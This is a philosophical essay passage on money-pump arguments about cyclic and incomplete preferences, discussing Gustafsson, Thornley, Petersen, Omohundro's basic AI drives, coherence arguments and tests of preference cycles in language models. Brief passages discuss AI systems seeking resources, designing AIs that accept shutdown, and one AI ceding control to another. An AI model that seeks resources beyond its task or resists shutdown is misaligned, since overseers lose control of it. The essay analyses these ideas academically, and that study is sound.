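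One possible fault in cyclic preferences, which Levy attributes to Gustafsson, is that they cannot produce a stable choice. If Nora keeps comparing the cup in her hand with the one she prefers to it, and swapping is free, she will go from A to C to B and back to A without ever settling on one. That would be a serious problem, but only for someone who keeps swapping. If she uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule and considers all the cups on the counter each time, she may keep A and drink it. Her choice will still depend on cups she won't drink, so the café worker can decide which cup she ends up with by removing one of the others: if he takes away A she drinks B, if he takes away B she drinks C, and if he takes away C she drinks A. She would have reason to dislike this if she wanted to make up her own mind, but not if she didn't care how she came by her coffee.

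The other candidate is inconsistent evaluation, which is closer to what Lewis described. Piper applies it to Mr. S, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. By transitivity, the last two preferences imply that he prefers B to A, which reverses the first. The same reasoning reverses each of the others. But this is a contradiction only if we assume that his preferences should be transitive, and cyclic preferences by definition are not.

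The assumption is reasonable if preferences are judgements about how good things are. Suppose Nora thinks that each cup has some amount of goodness, and she prefers one cup to another because it has more. Then A has more than B, B has more than C, and C has more than A, so A has more than itself. That is as clear a mistake as the man's 120%, whether or not she minds losing money. But Nora's preferences don't seem to mean this. She prefers A to B because it has less sugar and she can't taste the difference, and she prefers C to A because she can taste that it is sweeter. These are true statements about the cups that don't involve a total amount of goodness.

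Omar has even less to retract. He prefers one painting to another when most of the members do, and each of his three preferences matches their votes. To fault his preferences, a critic would have to show that it is irrational to prefer whichever of two paintings the majority prefers.

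## Does the answer change for incomplete preferences?

Omar can rank any two paintings, but his rankings run in a circle. Someone with incomplete preferences, by contrast, cannot rank some pairs of options. Gustafsson's example is a person who cannot compare an apple with an orange. This preferential gap violates Completeness, the axiom of Expected Utility Theory that rules out such gaps.

Gustafsson argues that a money pump shows incomplete preferences to be irrational too. His argument needs more premises than the one against cyclic preferences, and whether the agent minds a loss matters at an earlier step. Unless she would mind losing something, it is hard even to say how a gap in her preferences differs from indifference.

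### Telling a gap from indifference

Suppose a greengrocer lets Leila pick one of the two fruits. If she has a gap between them, she may take either, just as she may if she is indifferent. Gustafsson imagines someone whose preferences satisfy Expected Utility Theory and replaces each indifference with a gap. The new preferences violate Completeness, but they are no easier to exploit than the old ones and make no practical difference. So Completeness has no practical substance unless something else distinguishes gaps from indifference.

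A small bruise can distinguish indifference from a gap. Leila prefers a fresh apple to a bruised one. If she were indifferent between the fresh apple and the orange, she would prefer the orange to the bruised apple. If she has a gap, she may still be unable to rank the bruised apple against the orange. Gustafsson builds this into a principle he calls Weak Insensitivity to Souring. If an agent has a gap between X and Y, then at least one of them has a souring, a version the agent likes less than the original, that the agent still cannot rank against the other option. He treats the principle as a stipulation. If every souring of either option would let the agent rank the two, he counts the case as indifference.

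One can picture a gap by treating Leila as undecided between several complete rankings, so that she prefers one fruit to another only if it ranks higher in all of them. Say she scores fruit for crunch and for juice. The apple gets 10 for crunch and 0 for juice, and the orange gets the reverse. She gives crunch a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives juice the rest, but she can't be more precise. If crunch has a weight of 0.4, the apple scores 4 and the orange 6. If it has a weight of 0.6, the apple scores 6 and the orange 4. A bruise that lowers the apple's crunch to 9 reduces its scores to 3.6 and 5.4, so the apple still ranks higher in some rankings and lower in others. The orange ranks higher in all of them only once the apple's crunch falls below about 6.7.

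This test works only if Leila minds the bruise. If she doesn't, the greengrocer would have to make the apple worse for her in another way, such as by adding a fee or a longer walk to the shop. Suppose that she is indifferent to every tradeable good except apples and oranges, and to everything that could make one apple or one orange worse than another. Then neither fruit has a souring, so she cannot show a gap by still lacking a preference between them when one is soured. Gustafsson stipulates that such an agent counts as indifferent, so Leila doesn't violate Completeness.

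Some agents of this kind could display a gap in another way. Rosa chooses a painting for a club with two members, and she prefers one painting to another exactly when both members do. One member ranks the paintings harbour, meadow, portrait, and the other ranks them portrait, harbour, meadow. So Rosa prefers the harbour to the meadow, but she has no preference between the portrait and either of them. She cares about nothing else, including scratches and fees, so none of the paintings has a souring. But if she were indifferent between the portrait and each of the others, her preferences would not be transitive.

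Gustafsson mentions a similar test, which Broome proposed for telling equal value from incomparable value. It compares both options with every possible third option, not only sourings. Gustafsson does not use it for preferences because he wants to argue for transitivity, and the test would make part of transitivity true by definition.

*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) sets out the exact conditions under which small changes to an option reveal incompleteness. It concludes that such arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and that arguably they do so only if the preferences are complete. Leila's case suggests why incompleteness may be the less troubling explanation. If her preferences were complete, she would be indifferent between the fresh apple and the orange, and between the orange and the bruised apple, but would prefer the fresh apple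 to the bruised one. That would violate transitivity, whereas incompleteness explains the same choices without doing so.

### An apple for an orange, an orange for a bruised apple

The simplest pump for a gap has two offers. Leila holds the fresh apple, and the greengrocer offers her the orange for it. If she accepts, he offers her a bruised apple for the orange. She knows about both offers in advance. She may accept the first because she doesn't prefer the apple to the orange, and the second because she doesn't prefer the orange to the bruised apple. If she accepts both, she ends up with a bruised apple when she could have kept the fresh one, and she violates the Principle of Unexploitability. Gustafsson, who traces the example to the philosopher Ruth Chang, calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump.

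Unlike the Upfront Money Pump, this pump does not force the agent to lose anything. Leila could keep the apple, or take the orange and stop there, without acting against any of her preferences. If she stops at the orange, the greengrocer has only exchanged one good fruit for another. Gustafsson therefore thinks such pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes.

Gustafsson calls this pump non-prohibiting, which is slightly weaker than the natural label, permitting. A pump is permitting if rationality permits the agent to go along at every step. He thinks that when someone has a gap between two options, choosing either is "not irrational" but also not rationally permitted in the full sense. He adds that the difference between the labels doesn't matter for his argument.

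An agent can suffer this loss without a trader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes Abraham's choice between saving Isaac and obeying God by sacrificing him. Staying at home is better than turning back at the foot of the mountain, but Abraham may be unable to compare either option with the sacrifice. He could therefore reasonably set out and then reasonably turn back, ending up with a worse outcome than if he had stayed at home.

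Rosa could suffer a similar loss even though nobody can charge her anything she minds paying. A dealer offers her the portrait for the harbour, and then the meadow for the portrait. If she accepts both trades, she ends up with a painting that both members like less than the harbour. She hasn't violated the Principle of Unexploitability, because the meadow is not a souring of the harbour, but she has followed a dominated strategy in Thornley's broader sense. So an agent that cares about no currency can still lose by its own standards, as long as it prefers some options to others.

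Gustafsson thinks that if accepting both offers is irrational, Leila should have refused the first. He assumes that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice, provided that the agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational. Nobody can choose a whole series at once, he argues, so a rule that forbids the series but none of its choices could never help anyone avoid it. In the first choice, Leila gave up the fresh apple, which she prefers to the bruised apple she ends up with. He does not blame the second choice, because by then the fresh apple was gone and she turned down only an orange that she doesn't prefer to the bruised apple.

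Rabinowicz suggested a counterexample. Suppose Leila is undecided between two rankings. One puts the orange first, the fresh apple second and the bruised apple last, and the other puts the fresh apple first, the bruised apple second and the orange last. The first ranking supports her first swap and the second supports her second, but neither supports making both. So the series is irrational even though each swap has something in its favour. Gustafsson objected that this version treats each swap in isolation, and Rabinowicz amended it so that Leila wrongly expects to keep the orange. Gustafsson replied that the irrationality of the series still gives her no guidance at any particular moment. It is fair to demand such guidance from a rule, but a plan made beforehand could provide it for the second choice.

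### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson argues that if the first swap is irrational when Leila goes on to accept the second, it is also irrational when she keeps the orange. He holds that a choice's rationality can depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what she actually does. From this and his other assumptions, he derives a rule called Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. The rule forbids an agent to pass up X for a later choice between a souring of X and some Y, if she doesn't prefer Y to that souring.

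Following this rule protects Leila from the two-offer pump because it tells her to keep the fresh apple. But Gustafsson then designs a longer pump in which the same caution makes her lose.

In the Precaution Money Pump, Leila again starts with the fresh apple. The greengrocer makes up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one. He offers her a slightly bruised apple, then a badly bruised apple, then a fresh orange, and finally a dry orange. Suppose the apples' crunch scores are 10, 9 and 8, and the dry orange's juice score is 9. Then she has a gap between every apple and every orange. She reasons from the last offer to the first.

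| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Verdict with the rule of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Dry orange | Fresh apple | May do either |
| Third | Fresh orange | Fresh apple or dry orange | Must accept |
| Second | Badly bruised apple | Fresh orange | May do either |
| First | Slightly bruised apple | Badly bruised apple or fresh orange | Must accept |

At the third offer, refusing might leave her with the dry orange, which is worse than the fresh one, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the fresh one. So the rule requires her to take the fresh orange. At the first offer, refusing might leave her with the badly bruised apple and could not lead to anything she prefers to the slightly bruised one. So she has to take the slightly bruised apple, although she could have kept the fresh apple by refusing four times. This pump is forcing, at least for someone who accepts the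 rule.

The pump also requires that each fruit can get slightly worse without closing the gap. Weak Insensitivity guarantees this for only one of them, so Gustafsson adds a premise called Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity. Under this premise, if a gap remains after a souring of one option, it must also remain after some souring of the other. He reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the options compare, and that if this perplexity persists when one option gets slightly worse, it should also persist when the other does.

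The extra premise is hard to justify for agents that care about very little. Suppose Leila minds bruises on apples but doesn't care about anything that could make one orange worse than another. The dry orange is then as good to her as the fresh one, so she risks nothing by refusing the third offer. Since she could still end up with the fresh apple or an orange, she has no reason to accept a bruised apple at either of the first two offers, and the pump fails. Symmetry would make her irrational for having a gap that can be tested only by bruising the apple, but it seems odd to require someone to care about the quality of oranges before she is allowed to be unsure how they compare with apples.

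Gustafsson considers the related objection that someone may be unable to compare existing with never existing, and there seems to be no slightly worse way of never existing. He replies that we can restrict the premise to outcomes the agent might face in some decision. This reply does not help with Leila's oranges, since the greengrocer can offer her one at any time.

The rule of caution is also doubtful. Suppose Leila thinks that if she refuses the third offer, there is a 10% chance that she will end up with the dry orange and a 90% chance that she will keep the fresh apple. If crunch has a weight of 0.4, this gamble has an average score of 4.14, against 6 for the fresh orange. If crunch has a weight of 0.6, the gamble averages 5.76, against 4. So she doesn't prefer the fresh orange to the gamble, but the rule requires her to take it. A small risk of dryness would be a good reason to take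 the fresh orange if she were indifferent between it and the fresh apple, but she has a preference gap between them, so the small risk doesn't settle the choice.

Gustafsson could answer that his rule does not depend on how Leila ranks gambles, since he applies it even to someone who is certain that she will later make the harmless choice. Suppose Leila swaps her fresh apple for the orange in the two-offer pump, certain that she will keep it, and then surprises herself by accepting the bruised apple. According to Gustafsson, one of her choices must have been irrational, and it wasn't the second, so it was the first. But the first swap was reasonable given what she expected, and it is unclear what she should have done instead. If anything went wrong, it seems to have been her failure to follow her plan.

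### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes to prevent this kind of surprise with a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. If Leila follows it in the two-offer pump, she may swap the fresh apple for the orange, but she will then refuse the bruised apple. In the four-offer pump, she may turn down the fresh orange, but she will then refuse the dry one. Knowing this, she has no reason to accept a bruised apple at either of the first two offers, so she ends up with the fresh apple or the fresh orange.

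The policy never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy excludes Y because she prefers X to it. This would make her act against a preference only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she would prefer X to both, and she would not have turned down X knowing that Y and Z were the alternatives.

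The coffee drinker can't avoid the money pump this way, because Leila's policy only settles choices that an agent's preferences leave open. To keep her cup and her coin, the coffee drinker has to refuse three lumps when she holds one, although she prefers three.

Gustafsson discusses a similar policy called the Conservative Approach, which he takes from Rabinowicz. An agent following it adopts a plan and sticks to it unless she prefers to do something else. Gustafsson agrees that this never requires anyone to choose against her preferences, and that it would block his argument for Completeness if rationality required everyone to follow it. But he denies that rationality requires this. Suppose Leila planned to keep her fresh apple and now faces the fourth offer. She had no reason to prefer that plan to ending up with the dry orange. She would have ruled out the dry orange only because she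 could have had the fresh one, and that option is gone. He therefore sees nothing irrational in taking the dry orange now, since options that are gone should not affect which choices are rational.

This objection convincingly defends someone who abandons her plan, but it is a much weaker criticism of someone who keeps to it, because she doesn't prefer the dry orange to the apple and has no reason to switch. So even if the policy is optional, Leila can follow it and lose nothing. The only one of Gustafsson's principles that condemns any of her choices at the moment she acts is his rule of caution, so the case against her rests on that rule.

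Sami Petersen proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which he wrote in response to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI system that would willingly shut down when someone pressed a button, and John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that such gaps lead agents into dominated strategies. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent finds the plans that are acceptable from its current position and chooses one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point.

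Petersen shows that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. When no chance events are involved, this is true whether the agent makes a new plan at every step, reasons backward from the end, or makes one plan and keeps to it. When chance events are involved, the result for agents that keep making new plans requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. For agents that reason backward, he proves a version without this restriction. He also shows that the protection depends partly on remembering earlier options, since a similar rule without this memory fails to protect some agents that reason backward.

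His proofs require only that the agent's preferences contain no circle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. This condition is weaker than full transitivity. Even a short-sighted agent that meets it is safe from pumps that rely on its strict preferences at every step, as long as the pump involves no chance events. This does not contradict Gustafsson, because his four-offer pump also uses the rule of caution. A short-sighted Leila would refuse the slightly bruised apple at the first offer.

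Leila's choices under the policy don't show that she has completed her preferences. This matters because Gustafsson holds that a gap is irrational if someone has to revise it to avoid a money pump. Once Leila has given up the fresh apple, she reliably keeps the orange instead of the bruised apple, just as if she preferred it. But if she met the same two fruits on another day, without having turned anything down, she might take either. Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict that it will drink, but this does not show that it preferred water when it set out.

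The comparison answers the objection that the gap has disappeared, but it would not reassure someone who wanted the mule to remain easy to redirect after it had started walking. Petersen also allows that gaps may in effect close when an agent encounters options it had not considered. He proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far this can go, and that no gap closes if no new options appear.

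Halstead (2015), in *The Impotence of the Value Pump*, argues that losing out in a money pump gives no reason to believe that someone is irrational. He thus rejects an assumption that Gustafsson and the defenders of such policies largely share, that an agent should avoid the loss. He applies this to arguments for the axioms of Expected Utility Theory and to arguments that no two options can be incomparable. He also applies it to arguments that past choices matter for later ones, so on his view a pump could not show that Leila ought to follow Thornley's policy either.

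If Halstead is right, the Principle of Unexploitability is false and the case against cyclic preferences is weaker. His claim is easier to accept for Leila than for the coffee drinker. When Leila ends up with a bruised apple, she has made two choices between things she could not compare, neither of them against her preferences or her better judgement. But she knew about both offers and could have had the fresh apple at no cost, so it is hard to deny that she managed her affairs badly. Someone who agrees can still blame her lack of a policy rather than her preferences.

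### If Leila does not mind the loss

Suppose the greengrocer takes coins instead of handing over inferior fruit, and that Leila, like Nora, is indifferent only to money. In the four-offer pump, he first asks for one coin, then for two, then offers an orange for her apple, and finally offers an orange for her apple and a coin. None of the fees makes an outcome worse for her, so under the rule of caution she may accept or refuse each offer.

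Nora had to hand over her dollar because refusing would have led to a cup she liked less. Leila never has to hand over a coin. If she does, she is in the same position as Paul, who gave away a dollar although his preferences were well-ordered. The payment isn't a loss to her, and it doesn't result from how she ranks the fruit.

A critic can't use the direct argument either. Nora preferred another cup whichever of the three she took. But if Leila is choosing between an apple and an orange, she can take either without preferring the other. If a bruised apple is added, she will leave it because she prefers the fresh one, and the fresh apple and the orange will both still be acceptable.

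Gustafsson does not require anyone to have considered every pair of options. He compares preferences to a calculator, which does not store the answer to every sum but can work it out when someone asks. Similarly, a person with complete preferences needs only a way of ranking two options when she compares them. Leila has compared the apple with the orange and still ranks neither above the other. A critic might say that she ought to make up her mind. A calculator that gave no answer to some sums would be defective because every sum has a correct answer, but it isn't obvious that every comparison of fruit has one.

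Gustafsson assumes Completeness in his arguments for transitivity and for the two axioms about gambles. If Leila may keep the gap in her preferences, those arguments do not apply to her as they stand. His argument against cyclic preferences does not assume Completeness, so it still applies to the coffee drinker and her coin.

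## Can an agent with goals afford to be indifferent to resources?

Nora, Paul and Leila can give dollars away without regret because the dollars would never have bought them anything they want. Few agents are in that position. Someone who wants coffee, fruit or a place to sleep has a reason to keep money even if they don't value money itself. So perhaps a trader can exploit any agent that has both cyclic preferences and goals, as long as he takes something it needs for those goals.

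AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a simple version of this reply. Someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, a quince to an apple, and any fruit to nothing. They pay a tiny amount for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with and less money. If money also buys fruit, losing money means losing fruit, which they want.

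That last step requires an assumption that the example doesn't state. A person who prefers any fruit to nothing may still want only one piece. If they have a quince in their hand and $1,000 in the bank, losing a few cents won't reduce how much fruit they eat. The loss matters only if they want more fruit than they can afford, or if they aren't sure how much money they will need.

### What works like money?

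The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that resources matter to almost any agent. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his talk on that paper, uses the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot needs space, time, energy and matter to play, so it will try to get more of them, although it cares only about chess.

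The talk also describes a money pump without a trader. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without reaching a place they are content with. Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". Nora gives away a dollar and gets nothing for it, so she is exploited if an agent's values determine only what counts as a benefit. If they also determine what counts as a loss, she isn't exploited, and Omohundro agrees with Gustafsson. He has little need to choose between these readings because he thinks more resources help with almost every goal.

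In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote more cautiously that most goals require resources and that having more resources usually makes better outcomes possible. That is enough for a forecast about AI systems, but a claim about every rational agent would have to hold without exceptions.

Anyone who builds a money pump must first choose which resource to extract. Money is convenient because payments add up and most people would rather have more of it, all else being equal. It is harder to tell what an unfamiliar agent would want to keep. Even a farmer who needs water in a drought would want less of it in a flood. We can't tell whether something works like money for an agent without knowing what the agent is trying to do.

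Even when an agent's payments add up, the harm to the agent may not grow in proportion. Losing $2 may be no worse than losing $1, while losing $3 may be a disaster.

### A thousand dollars and a ferry ticket

Suppose Hugo plans to emigrate in three years on a ferry that will cost $100. He has $1,000 and no income, his meals are free, and he wants money only for the ferry. He also has the coffee drinker's preferences over one lump of sugar (A), two (B) and three (C). Every morning a trader runs the Upfront Money Pump on him and asks for $1.

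Hugo pays on each of the first 900 mornings because, like Nora, he prefers A to B, and refusing would lead to B. He then has $100 left and has lost nothing he cares about. If he paid another dollar on the 901st morning, he could no longer afford the ferry.

But he won't pay that dollar, because presumably he doesn't prefer one lump without the ferry to two lumps with it. So he turns down the first offer, accepts B, and still emigrates. The trader has made $900, and Hugo has lost nothing he wanted. A man who didn't notice he was down to his last $100 might miss the ferry, but that would be a mistake of inattention.

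The first 900 payments are harmless only because Hugo will stop in time. If he had to agree at the start to all 901 payments or none, the first dollar would be as harmful as the last, because keeping any one of them would let him take the ferry.

An agent that needs some amount of a resource has a reason to limit its losses, though it may be indifferent to any loss that leaves it enough. Hugo can limit his losses by putting $100 in a sealed envelope, without changing how he ranks cups of coffee. The appeal to resources therefore shows only that he has a reason to limit his losses, not that his preferences are irrational.

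Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which Hugo knowingly gives up something he cares about, and a trader may be able to create one. When Hugo is down to $100, the trader can ask for a one-in-a-million chance of taking a dollar. If Hugo would run that risk to have one lump instead of two, he gives up some of his chance of catching the ferry. Under the ban on rational luck, that one morning would count against his preferences on every other morning too. Gustafsson's argument therefore doesn't depend on how many of Hugo's payments are harmless, though that number matters a great deal for predicting what will happen to him.

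Uncertainty helps the trader more. Suppose Hugo is only 99% sure that the fare will be $100, and he divides the remaining 1% equally among the 900 whole-dollar fares from $101 to $1,000. Each of the first 900 dollars he loses then raises his chance of missing the ferry by 1 in 90,000. If that risk is small enough for him to accept in return for the cup he prefers, he pays from the first morning on, even though each payment makes him less likely to catch the ferry, which he wants to do. After 900 mornings, his chance of missing it has risen by 1 percentage point.

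This is a good reason to expect real agents to mind small losses, since they are rarely certain how much they will need. But it assumes that Hugo wants the highest possible chance of emigrating. If he is satisfied with any chance of at least 99.5%, he can lose up to $450 without minding.

### Goals that need few resources, or none

*AI prediction case study 5* assesses Omohundro's forecast about the drives of AI systems. It finds strong support for the weak claim that an AI system could end up with these drives, but says that the strong claim, that it very likely would, needs more assumptions. It also says that only specially tailored or unusual goals would safely rule the drives out.

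Hugo's goal is a common kind, since most errands take a fixed amount of something and are then finished. But he is unusually certain that he has enough. So whether a modest goal makes an agent indifferent to losses also depends on what the agent believes and how much risk it accepts.

Other goals make an agent welcome a loss. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A trader who took its money would be helping it. The same article describes two systems with the same goals, the weaker of which might destroy itself to let the stronger one take control. The weaker system cares about resources because its goals depend on them, but it has no reason to mind which system holds them. A trader who shared its goals could take everything it had without making it worse off by its own standards.

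The reply also fails to cover goals about present actions, but for a different reason. Someone who wants only to keep silent for the next minute needs nothing that a trader could take away afterwards. Ines's goal is action-directed too, but it extends into the future. She wants to ring the bells on each of the next hundred days, so she still has resources to protect, namely the bells, her health and a free hour at noon.

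The reply therefore applies to agents that want to achieve something later, could use more resources to do it, and aren't sure they already have enough. That probably includes most people and many of the AI systems that worry Omohundro, but it doesn't include Nora.

### Who has a complaint?

Someone else may object to Nora's payments even if she does not. Suppose three programs that buy office supplies for a company each give a trader $1 for nothing. The first has cyclic preferences and wants to keep the money. The second also has cyclic preferences but, like Nora, doesn't care about money. The third has well-ordered preferences and, like Paul, doesn't care about money either. Only the first has lost anything by its own standards, but the company has lost a dollar in every case, so it has as much reason to replace the third program as the other two.

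The company objects that the programs do not share its wish to keep its money. AI Impacts illustrates the difference with an assistant that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. Its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and then the assistant buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they have wasted $2, although each of them is consistent. In its April 2021 page, AI Impacts therefore doubts that coherence gives an outsider any motive beyond wanting the agent's preferences to match its own.

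An outsider can also have a reason to preserve an agent's cyclic preferences. The trader who profits from the coffee drinker's cycle would lose that income if she corrected it. Many companies also stay in business even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like Omar's. Perhaps nobody tries to exploit them, or perhaps voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

Competition also puts pressure on agents to be coherent. *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of things that copy themselves and respond to situations by fixed reflexes. Some have reflexes that turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Others never undo their own work, so they reach a given situation more reliably, and they spread if that situation helps them make copies. Once coherent agents are common, they start to seek out incoherent ones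 and take their resources. The essay adds that this pressure is weaker for machine-learning models, which mostly train alone.

This story holds even if the losers don't mind losing. A shopkeeper who gives his takings to strangers will probably go bankrupt before his rival, whether he is confused or generous. His bankruptcy shows that generous shopkeepers tend to disappear, but not that he reasoned badly.

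Selection may not even favour the more coherent agent. A commenter on the essay compares an agent that takes one unit of time per step and never errs with one that takes 0.99 units and errs in 1% of steps. The quicker agent wins a race of *n* steps if it makes no mistakes, which has a probability of 0.99^*n*. This is above one half for races of up to 68 steps. But if the agents do many tasks in a row, and a mistake spoils a task without shortening it, the careful agent completes more tasks per hour if each task has at least two steps. Which agent survives therefore depends on whether the environment rewards winning races or completing work, and neither of these is a standard of rationality.

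Omohundro hoped to make an argument that did not depend on such accidents. He pointed out that markets and evolution can only penalize weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting at the time. A system that can rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove it, unless doing so took too many resources. The system would judge by its own standards whether a weakness was worth removing. Hugo would find a $900 weakness, but he does not care about losing the money, so even a small repair might not be worth his trouble.

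### A push towards having goals

Katja Grace, who wrote both AI Impacts pages, argues that pressure to become coherent is also pressure to become more goal-directed, which roughly means behaving consistently across situations in ways that bring about certain outcomes. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that leaves the user paying $6 to use the gym only in the evenings.

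If the assistant wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, but weighs the two differently at each purchase, then it has wasted money it wanted the user to keep, which gives it a reason to change. It would not have this reason if it wanted exactly this series of purchases, as an onlooker could suppose.

Grace expects an exploitable agent to change no more than necessary. A trader could profit from an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, just as he could from the person with two prices for an apple. Grace thinks this agent is more likely to settle on a single price, such as twelve, than to acquire a taste for trading back and forth. It would then waste less and get more of what it already wanted, so it would look more goal-directed.

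She makes no claim about how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. In her April page, she lists four conditions for the pressure to change an agent from within: the agent must be able to notice the problem, the risk of loss must be large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent (which she doubts is guaranteed), and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Hugo fails the second condition for 900 mornings, and Nora fails the third every time. She also says there that coherence arguments apply only to creatures whose own choices might thwart their preferences.

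In the comments on AI Impacts' March essay, Richard Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer of expected utility. If the definition refers only to behaviour, every agent qualifies. Grace wanted to include the agent's internal preferences, but Ngo thought her account of those preferences still relied on behaviour. He compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points within a game, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but doctors still have no well-defined quantity to measure.

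Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, answered that proving doctors should assign health points when deciding whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo accepted that such a system might help set priorities but said it would mislead anyone trying to design an artificial liver. For money pumps, this distinction matters most when the agent is a machine, because people can often say what they would rather keep, while someone first has to work out which of a machine's internal states, if any, amounts to minding a loss.

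Shah replied that he agreed with much of Grace's argument, which works if one assumes that an agent cares about fairly simple things. He had meant to deny that an agent must care about things just because it is intelligent. Grace then distinguished agents that weakly have goals, meaning that they are at least sometimes driven towards something, from agents that pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence could push the first kind of agent towards becoming the second, but it might have no effect on an agent with no goals. The argument from resources has the same limit, because it applies only to agents that already want some outcome.

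### Cycles in language models

Language models sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models four sets of fifty items and had them choose between every pair of items in each set. Depending on the set, the models picked the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should kill, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. To rule out simple biases, the researchers varied the wording, the order of the two items and their labels.

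The paper tested whether a single ranking plus random error could explain the answers. If so, a model that chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each should choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly every combination of model and task failed this test. A model can fail without having cyclic preferences. For example, a model that chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, fails the test but still ranks A first. But the paper also reports a clear cycle, in which the model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

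If a model says that city A has more people than B, B more than C, and C more than A, it must be wrong about at least one pair, because each city's population is a number. The man who gave rain and no rain a 60% chance each made a similar mistake. Circular answers about jokes may not contain a mistake, since there may be no such fact about jokes.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to use each of the three rankings from Omar's club. It will then choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, as if the members took turns deciding instead of voting.

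Whether a trader could pump such a model depends on how often the ranking changes. Suppose the model holds A and treats every offer as the last. The trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a fee too small to affect the choice. If the model draws a new ranking for each offer, it accepts all three with a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. If it keeps one ranking throughout the conversation, it never accepts all three, because no single ranking supports every swap. Its answers to separate questions don't show which would happen. If the model does draw a new ranking for each offer, its preferences change between offers, so Gustafsson's argument does not apply.

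Economists can measure how inconsistent a shopper's choices are by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 one week, and a shopper buys one apple and four pears for $9. The next week the prices are reversed, and she buys four apples and one pear, again for $9. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $6, so her choices form a cycle. A trader who could buy each basket at the other week's prices and sell it to her when she wanted it would make $3 on each, or $6 in total. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) is about a measure of this kind, which divides the trader's profit by the shopper's spending, in this case $6 by $18, or one third.

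A related measure, the critical cost efficiency index, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully consistent choices. The shopper would score about 0.67, because her inconsistency disappears only if one ignores alternatives that cost more than two thirds of what she spent. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, now an old model, averaged above 0.997 on budgeting tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The tasks involved only two goods, which leaves less room for inconsistency. *Revealed Rationality* also reports a later finding that telling a model to answer as a biotechnology expert or an economist made its choices substantially less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama was less consistent than human subjects in choices about risk, while Qwen was more consistent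 than they were in choices about sharing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that language models have coherent value systems and don't just repeat biases in their training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few cycles when models had to state their choice in a single token (roughly a word or part of one), which shows what they prefer before they reason. These results don't necessarily conflict with the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found, since a model may be consistent about investments but not about jokes.

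None of these results shows a model losing something it values by trading around a cycle. Chawla and colleagues asked for choices between items and charged nothing for them. The efficiency scores measure inconsistency as lost money, but that money exists only in the prompt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* comes closer to identifying a currency, because every model in it followed a rule that favours higher average returns and lower risk. Yet choosing the larger of two described sums shows little about what a model would give up to keep one. An experimenter could test that first, for example by checking whether a model will accept a duller task to keep some of its remaining computing time. If it will, they could then run the Upfront Money Pump on one of the model's cycles and ask for computing time at the first offer.
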